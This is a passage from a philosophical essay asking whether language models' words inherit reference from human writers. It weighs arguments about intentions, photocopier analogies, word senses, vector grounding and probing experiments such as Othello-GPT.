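Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message with a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand in the shape of the same sentence. The ants' trail isn't about Peano, or about anything else. Suppose that a language model trained on the sentence Luke read outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Neither Luke nor the model has met Peano or could tell him from Gödel, so that is no reason to group the model with the ants. Luke, unlike the ants, is connected to Peano through other people's use of the name, and so is the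 model's training text. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a model's inputs as "forms with particular histories of referential use".

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model's word refers. The connection works for Luke because he belongs to a community of speakers, and it is unclear what a model would need to belong to one. It might need to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", which a model trained on text should do well. It might also need to intend to use words as the community does, and they leave that question open. They insist only that the intention can't be elaborate, because small children refer to people by name without thinking about speech communities.

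Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to use the screen fluently, most people would agree that he could refer to Peano. So isolation from the world does not by itself prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, and readers credit him with ordinary intentions, so the example doesn't show whether a system without intentions could also refer to Peano.

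### Does it take an intention to borrow a word?

Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark got the word from other people but is not using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this requirement prevents models from inheriting reference. The intention they require is modest, and a speaker may be unable to put it into words. She only needs to have acquired a concept of Peano from what she read, and that concept must explain why she says "Peano". If she later gave the name to an aardvark, a second concept would explain her new use.

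They argue that a model has no such intention. Engineers can train the same sort of network on amino acid sequences or brain scans, so nothing in the network marks its numbers as standing for words. If the model intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token.

Koch accepts for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but he thinks that the names they use still refer. A speaker who has learned a name doesn't need to intend to follow earlier usage each time, he argues, because people mostly use names automatically. It is enough that she doesn't intend to use the name *differently*, and a system without intentions trivially meets that condition. Learning a name takes more than making the same noise as other people, because something has to ensure that the learner's uses continue the earlier ones. An intention ensures this in people, and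 Koch argues that training ensures it in a model by adjusting the model until its use of words matches that in the texts. He grants that this is only a fact about how engineers now build models, and that they could train a system to depart from human usage.

Kripke's wording favours Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since he wrote of an intention, but his example favours Koch. The aardvark's owner fails to refer to Napoleon because he gives the name a new use, and a next-token predictor is not built to do that. If its training text includes the owner's diary, it will learn to follow each writer's use of the name, continuing the diary with sentences about an aardvark and histories of France with sentences about an emperor.

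Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar position using the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names. On this account, a model can use a name meaningfully because it depends on a language that already exists, but it can't be a *producer* in the practice of using that name. Producers are, roughly, the people whose dealings with the name's bearer keep the name attached to him.

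Hattiangadi and Schoubye also weaken their case by conceding that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning. The photocopier intends nothing, but it preserves the meaning of what Carson wrote. So a word can pass through a machine that has no intentions and still refer. But they deny that a language model preserves meanings in this way, and the obvious reason for doubt is that a model writes sentences nobody has written before.

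### From a photocopier to a new sentence

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to close this gap in stages. They call a word's meaning *basic* when an agent, meaning anything with beliefs, desires and intentions, produces the word directly, and *derivative* otherwise. They ask how much a system could do with derivative meaning alone, assuming it is not an agent.

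They start with a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a malfunctioning photocopier. Nobody meant to copy it, but "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the right kind of causal chain links it to the word the biographer wrote. Whole sentences on the copy keep their meaning for the same reason.

The next machine is a *unigram model*, the simplest kind of language model. It strings together single words picked at random from its training text, so common words come up more often. We can think of it as copying one occurrence of a word from the text at a time, so each word it puts out is a copy, like a word from the photocopier. If it puts out "Shakespeare", that word therefore refers to Shakespeare.

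Nearly all the strings it produces are gibberish. Very rarely, it produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by accident, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that even then the string as a whole means nothing. They compare the words to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. Each word's history connects it to human use but not to the other words in the string. The string lacks what they call the "glue" that makes a sentence out of words.

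A *bigram model*, which chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, supplies a little of this glue. It may write "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But "Shakespeare" influences the choice of "plays" only through "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald think short phrases from such a model may have meaning, but its longer sentences probably don't.

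Lederman and Mahowald then describe a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might return "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought of it, but it seems to mean that Plato was born in 1564. Unlike the unigram model, the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. They call this causal sensitivity, and their rough test for it is whether the output reliably has a certain feature when the input has it and lacks that feature when the input lacks it.

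For a language model, the feature can't just be correct grammar. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and means nothing. They propose *intelligibility* instead. A string is intelligible in English if it is possible for someone to understand an occurrence of it in line with the conventions of English. Large models seem to pass the test, because they nearly always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if engineers trained them on gibberish. So the individual words inherit their meanings from the occurrences the model learned from, and the sentence inherits its glue from the intelligibility of the training text. A model that states that Shakespeare was born in 2023 has still produced a meaningful sentence, because intelligible sentences can be false. (Lederman and Mahowald think the account runs into trouble with names that a model invents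 for itself.)

### Is intelligibility enough?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a string is intelligible in this sense if a reader can find a meaning for it. Readers can do that with an ant's trail too, so the model's text has only *ersatz* meaning, which readers give it by pretending a competent speaker wrote it. If "understand" instead requires the reader to arrive at the meaning the producer had in mind, nobody can understand a model's sentences, because the model had nothing in mind.

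The first half of this dilemma leaves out the requirement that words have a causal chain leading back to people who meant something by them. Intelligibility only joins the words into a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald say that a sentence the wind forms in the sand is intelligible without being meaningful. The ant's words also lack the required causal chain.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use the test for causal sensitivity to argue against the account. They imagine a corpus with the same statistics as ours but written in English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on it would be identical to ours, as with the planet whose people wrote our text about other things. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself.

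This is a good argument that a model can't *detect* what its training text means, but the photocopier can't do that either. It would make the same marks from a page of English*, and the copy would have its English* meaning. A machine can pass on a feature by responding to something else, as long as the two occur together in the texts it gets. The English* corpus is also intelligible to its writers, so the example doesn't show what happens when the input is unintelligible.

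Testing that while keeping the statistics the same would require a corpus that looks like English but that nobody meant anything by. Baggio and Murphy come close to describing one in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and suppose it is as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. They ask whether such a model would be of any philosophical interest and treat the answer as obvious, presumably no. A defender of inherited reference can agree, because nobody ever used the words in the trails to refer to anything, so the model's words would refer to nothing.

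### Pieces of words

This assumes that a model copies whole words, but a token may be only part of a word. Baggio and Murphy note that OpenAI's software for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such pieces can have a history of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the software merges characters that often occur together for the sake of efficiency, so it loses information about which units have meaning.

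Lederman and Mahowald answer a version of this worry by considering models trained on letters. A unigram model would produce letters at random, and even if a few of them happened to spell "Plato", they would refer to nobody. But a model that chose each letter based on the previous nine might produce real words quite reliably. That would be evidence that it was sensitive to how letters form words in its training text, and its words could then have derivative meaning. The test is whether the whole process reliably turns words into words, however small the pieces it works with. Photocopiers and fax machines work with ink and dots, which don't refer to Shakespeare, but the copies they make of his name still do.

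This reply seems right for the words a model outputs, since "motionlessness" appears in the text as a whole word even if the model produced it in two steps. It doesn't follow that the piece "lessness" refers to anything by itself.

### Bats and people called Muhammad

A photocopy of the word "bat" refers to whatever the original referred to. A language model, however, produces new occurrences of the word, and its training text contains many sentences about flying mammals and many about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what determines which kind of bat a new occurrence refers to. They think that for people, the speaker's intention determines this. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window", when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her word refers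 to the animal because she meant the animal, even though the circumstances strongly suggest a cricket bat. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model encodes the letters of "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, current models begin with a fixed list of numbers for each token and repeatedly adjust it based on the surrounding text, so "bank" in a passage about rivers ends up with different numbers from "bank" in a passage about loans. Mandelkern and Linzen make a related point about "Kim won't eat the kiwi". Even someone who can't look inside the model can usually tell from the neighbouring sentences whether the text is about a fruit or a bird.

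When a model writes "bat" in a paragraph about caves, the causal chain behind the word runs mainly through what people wrote about the animal. This is a reason to say that the word inherits its reference from those uses and not from reports of cricket matches. The reason is weaker than in Sita's case, because there is no intention here that could override the context. If a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, there may be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem right about such cases, but a paragraph about caves doesn't leave the reference open in this way.

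Names present the same difficulty on a larger scale, since millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this against the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that a name used by a system refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with that name. On this view, if a famous boxer is the dominant source for "Muhammad", a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

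This is a serious problem for anyone who assigns one referent to each name in a model's vocabulary, but less so for someone who assigns a referent to each occurrence of a name. Koch points out that a chatbot can also pick up a name from a message in the conversation, and the name would then keep that reference only within the conversation. The chatbot presumably got this customer's name from the bank's records or from the customer himself, and the chain from its answer leads back to him.

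### Water or oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history explains its reference even when people use it. He starts from the idea that an explanation tells us why one thing is the case rather than another. Paresis, for example, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and two people who never had syphilis don't, his untreated syphilis explains the difference. It would no longer explain the difference if the other two also had untreated syphilis.

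The history of the word "water" gives a reasonable explanation of why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since H₂O figures in that history and XYZ doesn't. But the history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because wherever people used it in the presence of H₂O, they also used it in the presence of oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether experts could settle this. Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O when they are talking science. But speakers would then have to defer to exactly the right class of chemists' remarks, and it is hard to see how they could without any beliefs about the matter. Chemists also don't always use the word so strictly. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept ordinary water, but in an isotope-sensitive study she may mean something more exact. Ostertag also considers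 the reply that nobody has to answer every "why this and not that?" question. He answers that simply citing the history no longer explains anything once everyone knows that oxygen is part of it too.

Ostertag has a strong case against the claim that history alone grounds reference, which is how Mandelkern and Linzen state their view. But his problem concerns how people came to use "water" for H₂O in the first place. However they did it, they had beliefs and intentions to do it with, and they did it long before anyone trained a model on their writing. The reference of a model's word is easier to explain. It refers to H₂O and not to oxygen because the writers' word did. This explanation passes Ostertag's own test, since being what the writers' word referred to is true of H₂O and false of oxygen.

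It does assume that the model's word takes its reference from the writers' word, which raises the question of intention again. Ostertag agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if models had intentions to refer, or if reference didn't require deference to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds. Koch in effect argues for a third possibility, that reference-borrowing requires continuity with other people's usage but not an intention to bring it about.

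### Democracy, here and us

Kripke and Putnam designed the theory for names and words such as "water". Baggio and Murphy accept, at least for the sake of argument, that causal histories suit such expressions, but they object to extending the result to words in general. They ask what "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" would trace back to. There was no sample to point at, and they think the history of such words ends in human concepts, not in things. They also ask what "here", "us" and "them" refer to when a model outputs them.

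Koch extends the account to some words other than names, using the notion of a *paradigm term*, a word that applies to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual examples. "Water", for instance, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in some sample. Koch follows other philosophers in holding that words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball), can work this way too. People can fix the reference of such a word by pointing to examples, even if they can't say what the examples have in common. The word can then pass from speaker to speaker, and from writers to a model, as a name does.

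Whether "democracy" is a paradigm term is debatable, but inheritance may not depend on the answer. A photocopied page about democracy is about democracy, however the word got its meaning for the writer. Lederman and Mahowald's account concerns derivative *meaning*, and it covers ordinary words and whole sentences as well as names. If "democracy" gets its meaning from concepts in people's heads, then a model's "democracy" can have that meaning derivatively. Baggio and Murphy show that the causal theory doesn't explain how every human word got its meaning, but this doesn't settle whether a model's word can share that meaning.

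The argument doesn't work for "here" and "us". A photocopy of a diary that reads "I am cold here" is still about the diarist and the place where she wrote. But a model's new sentence containing "here" doesn't copy any one person's sentence, so it has no writer whose location it could inherit. It can inherit the rule that "here" refers to the speaker's location, but that rule gives no clear result for a program that runs in several data centres at once, unless the conversation supplies a place. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out a similar problem with "tall". "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, but only if he is being compared with other children his age, and the speaker or the context has to supply that comparison.

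Baggio and Murphy also have a more radical objection. They hold that words never refer, and that only people do, using minds that connect language with the world. On this view, Luke's "Peano" doesn't refer to Peano by itself any more than the model's does. Yet they also want to say that a model's biography of Peano contains errors, which requires the text to be about him. So they suggest that a model's summary of articles on electrons can be *about* electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. This is a large concession, because if the summary is about electrons and is false when it misdescribes them, its words connect it to the world in the way an anchor requires, whether or not we call the connection reference.

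### Is the chain only more theory?

Putnam made another objection, which applies to causal theories of reference in general. The relabelling of Ajax, Betty and Chad kept every sentence true while "is a cat" came to apply to a dog. Suppose we try to rule out this relabelling by adding to the theory that the name "Ajax" goes back, through a chain of speakers, to Ajax. Under the new labels the name "Ajax" stands for Betty, so we reinterpret "goes back to" so that it holds between the name "Ajax" and Betty, and shift it for the other two names in the same way. The added sentence is then true as well. We can reinterpret words like "cause", "chain" and "baptism" in the same way, so the causal theory seems to be just more theory to reinterpret.

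The objection succeeds against anyone who expects a description of the causal chain to fix reference. A model gains no anchor by learning from its corpus that names refer through causal chains, since that sentence is just more text. But Kripke claimed that the chain itself fixes reference. Similarly, a foundling's mother is the woman who gave birth to her. If somebody reinterprets the word "mother" in the foundling's papers so that every sentence in them stays true of another woman, that woman doesn't become her mother. "Ajax" refers to Ajax because speakers actually got the name from people who gave it to him. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same distinction when they say that histories fix reference "whether or not those histories are known or accessible". Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke has a false theory of where it came from.

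A critic may object that the word "chain" in this reply is also open to reinterpretation. That is true, but it is equally true of every word in the objection. If this shows that nothing fixes reference, that holds for the people who wrote the corpus as much as for a model trained on it. Szangolies can't use the argument in that form, because he wants to say that a historian's words are about armies and rivers while a model's are not. Once he grants that people's words refer, something other than the truth of their sentences must fix the reference, and a defender of anchors can claim that the same thing reaches the model's words through its training text.

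### The words that inherit their reference

The remaining claim is about occurrences of words in context. When a model outputs a word, that occurrence refers to what the word referred to for the writers whose usage the model is following there. This holds without qualification only if training can take the place of an intention to defer, and Kripke's text does not settle whether it can. The photocopier example is the best reason to think it can, because even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that meaning can pass through a machine that has no intentions.

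The claim that a model's words inherit reference from human writers is strongest for proper names and for words like "water" and "gold", for which there is a detailed theory of how people borrow reference from one another. It is plausible for other paradigm terms. Words like "democracy" can probably inherit their meaning, although the causal theory doesn't explain what they inherit. A model's "here" and "us" inherit only a rule for determining what they refer to in a given context. A word with several senses inherits one of them only where the surrounding text shows which is meant.

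The observation terms of a Ramsey sentence, such as "wet" and "red", are good candidates for paradigm terms, though they are neither names nor words for substances, because people commonly teach them by pointing to wet things and red things. Even if they are not paradigm terms, photocopying a text would still preserve their meaning.

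## Does inherited reference reach what the model knows?

A photocopy of a weather report refers to rain, but the paper has no knowledge of rain. If a model's words have only the derivative meaning that a photocopy's words have, the model's output could likewise be about rain even though nothing inside the model is.

Unlike a sheet of paper, a model has parameters that store relations between words, which it learned in training. Because of these relations, it may continue a story about guests arriving in dripping coats by mentioning slippery steps. The relations are the model's theory of the world, so far as it has one, and an anchor is supposed to limit what they can be about. A model can't know that rain makes steps slippery unless some part of this theory is about rain.

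A word's history alone can't establish this. Søgaard imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting values. Both correctly predict "door" after "Benny slams the", but one relies on a link between slamming and doors and the other on a link between Benny and doors. The word "door" has the same history in both outputs, so if it refers in one it refers in the other, but only the first model has learned anything useful about doors. Søgaard adds that if a causal connection to human text were enough for understanding, we would have to credit a model with understanding even if it had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops.

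Closing the gap would require showing that some state inside the model is about rain and that the model's answers depend on that state.

### Smoke, hearts and rain

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models meet this demand. They set photocopiers aside, because the person who wrote the original explains why the copy means something. Most of a model's sentences are new and have no human author, so Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the source of their meaning in the model's internal states. In its final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for such a state to be about something in the world:

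- the state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes;
- a process of selection, such as evolution or training, gave the state the function of carrying that information.

Every effect carries information about its causes, as smoke does about fire. The wrinkled pages of a diary left out in a shower carry information about rain, but nobody would say that the wrinkles are about rain. Anything that represents rain must also be able to misrepresent it, which wrinkles can't do.

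The second condition allows for mistakes. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is pumping, because that is what helped animals with hearts survive. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well in silence. In the same way, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. When an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

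The chain from rain to a model might begin when a shower soaks a woman on her way to work. She feels the drops, recognises them as rain and writes in her online diary, "It rained all morning and my shoes are ruined." A company collects the page and converts "rained" into a numbered token. To predict the next token, the model looks up the *vector* for "rained", a list of perhaps several thousand adjustable values. If the model gave "shoes" a low probability, training adjusts those values slightly. After millions of passages by people who had been out in the rain, the vector reflects what rain does to shoes, roads and picnics. If rain had never made anything wet, people would have written about it differently, and training would have produced other values.

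How much information survives such a chain? Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A diarist writes "rain" on 90% of wet days and, through carelessness, on 10% of dry ones. Suppose also that a state in a model that reads the diary becomes active for 95% of the entries that say "rain" and for 5% of the others. The state is then active for 86% of wet days and 14% of dry ones, so when it is active the probability that it rained is

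$$\frac{0.3\times 0.86}{0.3\times 0.86+0.7\times 0.14}\approx 0.72.$$

The diary entry alone would have raised the probability from 30% to 79%. The extra link loses a little information, but the state still carries a good deal about weather the model never encountered.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people depend on such chains too, for instance when they talk about enriched uranium. They argue that a model is one more link in passing on testimony, though they concede in a 2026 summary for the Brains Blog that, unlike an animal, it depends on other people's contact with the world for everything. They claim only that some of a model's internal states are about things in the world, which is the part of the gap that matters for an anchor. They don't claim that models understand language or know what their words mean.

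### Rain or talk of rain?

The second condition is much harder to meet. When the state in the example is active, the probability that it rained is 72%, but the probability that the diarist wrote "rain" is 91%. The state carries information about both, so we have to ask which one training selected it for.

If it rained and the diarist wrote "sun", next-token training still raises the probability of "sun", because the model is trained to predict the text, whatever the weather was. This suggests that training selects the model's internal states for tracking what people write about rain, and that these states track rain itself only because people mostly write "rain" when it rains.

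A state that responded only to the word "rain" would not help the model predict a passage about guests in dripping coats that never uses the word. A state that tracked the weather in the scene would help, because it would raise the probability of "umbrella", "puddle" and "slippery". Passages about dripping coats tend to go on to mention puddles because rain causes both. So a full explanation of why the weather-tracking state survived training includes rain, although rain affected training only through what people wrote.

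The dispute is over how much of that explanation belongs to the state's function. A frog's detector cells respond to a pattern of light on its retina, and the pattern carries information about a fly. Philosophers who explain content by selection usually say that the cells are about the fly, because frogs survived by catching flies. But a model that learns by prediction only has to predict the right token, which corresponds to the pattern of light rather than the fly.

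That difference counts heavily against the claim that next-token training on ordinary prose selects states for tracking rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest only tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains, where the most efficient way to predict the text is to track whatever produced it. They dismiss the general worry about whether a state has one determinate content as misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. But in this case the question is whether the state represents the rain or the text, and a scientific explanation that mentions both doesn't answer it.

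### What further training could add

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers typically ask people to rate a model's answers partly on accuracy. When the raters check, a model that says it rained in Leeds on a certain day does well only if it did rain. States that help produce true answers persist because they carry information about the world, as the second condition requires.

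Grindrod objects that this further training is a marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if it determined whether they are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are different things. Many simple animals have states that are about something, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having such states.

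Cojocariu raises a harder objection to answer in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, written in 2026 for a journal issue dated 2023. He agrees that training involves real selection but questions what it selects for. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the animal whose states represent flies is also the one that needs to eat them. A rater, by contrast, compares a sentence with what she believes and scores it, and only the score affects the model. On his view, the model's connection to the world is only borrowed from the rater.

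His objection is strongest where raters are wrong. If most of them believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, training rewards the model for agreeing. Where belief and fact differ, training follows the belief, just as prediction followed the text when it differed from the weather. This happens less when raters look things up, and developers can sometimes do without raters, for example by rewarding a model when the program it writes passes a set of tests. But such tests are far more common for programming and arithmetic than for weather.

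Borrowing a connection to the world is not obviously a defect, since historians of Rome borrow theirs too. Cojocariu would answer, much as Szangolies did, that historians first had their own experiences to build on. Cojocariu holds that a child has contact with cats before she learns the word "cat", that the word only coordinates with this earlier contact, and that no training on text can supply the contact afterwards. If that is right, no kind of selection on text would help. But this is a claim about what a learner must have gone through, and anyone who accepts that words can inherit reference already denies that each user needs her own contact with everything she talks about.

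Søgaard raises another objection to the argument from further training. Suppose a text predictor is already so good at conversation that rating its answers changes none of its parameters. The resulting chatbot is identical to the predictor, but according to the argument, only the chatbot has states about the world. Søgaard thinks it is absurd that, if people then copied and shared both models, some copies would have such states and others wouldn't, even though nobody could tell them apart.

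Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical models can differ in what their states are about because of their histories. In their example, an untrained network happens to start with exactly the parameters of a trained one. They say its states are about nothing because nothing selected them. Maps can differ in the same way. If two towns happen to have the same street plan and each has its own surveyor, the two maps will be indistinguishable, but when one town closes a bridge, only that town's map becomes wrong. Likewise, the two identical models that learned from different planets could hold different information, true of different things, although no examination of the models themselves would show it.

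Søgaard's case differs from the two towns because the predictor and the chatbot learned from the same text. It is more like that of a surveyor who checks a finished map, finds no mistakes and changes nothing. Her check gives us a reason to trust the map, but it was already a map of the town. Søgaard's objection therefore weakens the view that only further training can make a model's states about the world, but it does much less to weaken the view that prediction had already made some of those states about the world and that ratings then hold them to a stricter standard.

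### Families, boards and cities

All of this assumes that models have internal states that function as described. The newest evidence comes from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which tested eleven models with between about 600 million and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, and the model had to infer a third. The prompts covered fourteen settings, including family trees and age comparisons. The larger models mostly did well, and they did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

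To find out how the models stored the relationships, Qin and colleagues swapped parts of the models' internal states. One prompt might read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and another might have the same wording but with the names Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers recorded the vectors the model computed at every word. They then replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve" and asked the model about Eve's family.

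If the model had attached "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should have named Daisy as her mother. Instead it behaved as if Alice were Eve's mother, Carol were Eve's daughter, and Carol were Alice's granddaughter. Eve had taken over Beth's whole position in the family. The main results come from fifty trials per condition with Google's Gemma-3-27B, and similar patterns appeared in every setting and every model that could do the task. Qin and colleagues found that models mostly store such relationships as separate links between pairs and combine them when a question requires it, rather than placing everyone in a single layout.

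Swapping the states changed the answers, so the models use the information in them. But Alice and her family existed only in the prompt, and the models tracked positions in the family just as well for a string of random letters as for a name. The states for these positions resemble the variables of a Ramsey sentence, to which any name can be attached. The experiment shows that the models have working machinery for a relational theory, but it leaves open whether the theories they learned in training are about anything.

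The best-known earlier experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so a player must know which colour is on which square to tell which moves are legal. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts. These listed only the moves, and the model had no access to a board or the rules. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the model can't have looked up its moves in a memorised table, because it also did well on sequences that weren't in its training data.

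Li and colleagues could read the position on the board from the model's internal states. When they altered the states to encode a different position, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal there. This is Coelho Mollo and Millière's best case that prediction alone can be enough for reference. The moves determine the position, so a list of legal moves can't misreport it the way a diarist can misreport the weather. Nothing in the training data would therefore lead the model to track something other than the board.

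Experiments on real places are mostly older and test less. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who tried to predict the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from the vectors of several language models. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found they could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal states of Meta's Llama 2 models in a similar way. But vectors can contain a great deal of information that the model never uses, so the experiments that alter the states are stronger evidence.

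Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how models use words for directions and colours. They gave models small grids made of text characters, with a few examples of how words such as "left" and "north" apply to them. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, could then apply related words that the examples had left out, and could also handle rotated grids. It did similarly well at matching colour names to the numerical codes that screens use for them.

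### Noughts and crosses, or fifteen

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a match between a model's states and the layout of the world's cities settles what those states are about. They cite Newman, among others.

Søgaard thinks Newman's objection fails here because the relation inside the model is fixed as the closeness of two vectors, measured by the angle between them. He is right that the experiments could have failed. Suppose a model assigns a different number to each of three towns, and we ask whether the numbers increase from west to east. Only one of the six possible orders would pass. But the test is hard to pass only because the researchers decided in advance that the first number goes with the first town and that the relation is "east of". They could do this because they already understood the names and the phrase. Fixing the relation between the vectors doesn't fix which relation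 in the world it stands for, and Newman's drawing of dots and lines had a fixed structure too.

An old puzzle shows how much this leaves open. Number the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board as follows:

$$\begin{matrix}2&7&6\\9&5&1\\4&3&8\end{matrix}$$

Every row, column and diagonal of the 3×3 magic square adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. In the game of fifteen, which has no board, two people take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, never reusing one, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Any record of a game of noughts and crosses, written as a list of numbered squares, is also a record of a game of fifteen.

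A model trained on a million such records would therefore have the same parameters whichever game the players had been playing. A researcher might find a state in it that is active when the first player has three in a row. Another researcher could describe the same state as active when the first player's numbers include three that add up to 15. If they altered the state, the model would predict different moves, and both descriptions would explain the change equally well. So an intervention can prove that a state affects the model's predictions without establishing what the state is about. The two cases differ in what the people who kept the records were doing, which is a fact about the history of the text.

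Williams, writing about models trained only on text, also thinks a match is not enough. The system must exploit the match, and this must explain its success at its task. He sees a difficulty here because such a model's tasks seem to begin and end with text. Søgaard thinks models can meet a condition of this kind, which he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of databases of facts. But the philosopher Frances Egan has objected that Shea's condition depends on which explanation of success we find simplest. The two games illustrate her worry, since the model's success has two explanations and neither is clearly simpler.

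### What a chain has to reach

If history settles what the structure leaves open, the chain from rain to the model must be of the right kind, and Cojocariu thinks it isn't. He accepts that the chain exists and that real fires helped cause what a model learned about "fire". But nothing in a model changes when a fire goes out, whereas a frog's detector stops responding when the fly leaves. He imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars, and calls it "a map of Earth carried to Mars". The settlers' use of "outside" soon changes because there is no air to breathe there, but the model still recommends a walk for fresh air.

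The comparison seems to concede the point in dispute, since a map of Earth is about Earth wherever somebody takes it. A settler who had not heard from home for twenty years would have outdated beliefs about London, but they could be outdated only because they were about London. The model on Mars lacks current information, which is a serious fault in an adviser, but historians never have current information about their subject either. Cojocariu also likens a model to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which can look exactly like a photograph although no cat sat for it. But by his own account, real fires contributed to what the model learned, so a photograph is the closer comparison, and a photograph is *of* the cat even if it doesn't refer to the cat as a name does.

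Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model's words can inherit reference, but argues that this doesn't explain how the inheritance guides what the model does. People have written about Paris in France and Paris in Texas, and about each as a place to live, a film setting and a destination. A model has to use the information that fits a given passage and suppress the rest. Rhee calls the organised set of descriptions, inferences and uses that goes with an expression its *referential profile*, and he thinks training stores these profiles as overlapping patterns of numbers. He regards the discovery of internal features for particular landmarks and facts as indirect evidence for this. He says it shows only that models may have a derivative form of reference with an internal structure, not that they refer as people do.

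Rhee's demand seems right, and it explains what was missing from the photocopy, which has a chain but no organisation. Profiles still can't replace the chain, because the model trained on noughts and crosses and the model trained on fifteen would have the same profile for every number.

Søgaard comes to a similar view after comparing five positions in the literature. Some writers hold that models have no semantics, and others that they have only relations of meaning between expressions. Those who credit models with reference attribute it to matching structure, to chains of use, or to human feedback on chatbots. Søgaard's own, sixth position combines internal structure with outside causes. He suggests that structure does more to fix what colour words refer to, and that chains of use do more for proper names. The two games give a reason to doubt the claim about colour words, because a state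 can have a rich structure and a real function and still need a history to make it about one thing rather than another.

The two parts also need different kinds of evidence. In the example of Benny and the door, both models have the same history in the training text, so studying the text can't distinguish them. Replacing the internal state for "slams" with the state for another verb might distinguish them, because it should change the prediction of the model that relies on slamming, while the other model should still predict a door.

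## Which words are the anchors, and how many are needed?

If people's use of words fixes what a model's words refer to, it might do so for every word in the training text or only for some. This matters because a Ramsey sentence needs some words to keep their meaning and others to be replaced by variables.

Four terms make useful test cases. "Wet" is a classical observation term. "Electron" and "phlogiston" are both theoretical terms, but only electrons exist. "Sherlock Holmes" is the name Arthur Conan Doyle gave his fictional detective.

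### If every word is an anchor

The simplest view is that a model inherits the meaning of every word understood by the people who wrote its training text. On this view, "electron" and "justice" are as fixed for the model as "wet" is, and all three are old terms in Lewis's sense. "Electron" was a new term in the 1890s, but it had become an old one long before anyone trained a language model.

This view handles the test cases well, because a model's word can inherit a failure to refer just as it can inherit a reference. A model's "phlogiston" names nothing because the chemists' word named nothing. "Sherlock Holmes" goes back to Doyle, not to a real detective. Philosophers disagree about whether such a name refers to nothing or to a fictional character that Doyle created, but whatever is true of the name when Doyle's readers use it can also be true when a model uses it.

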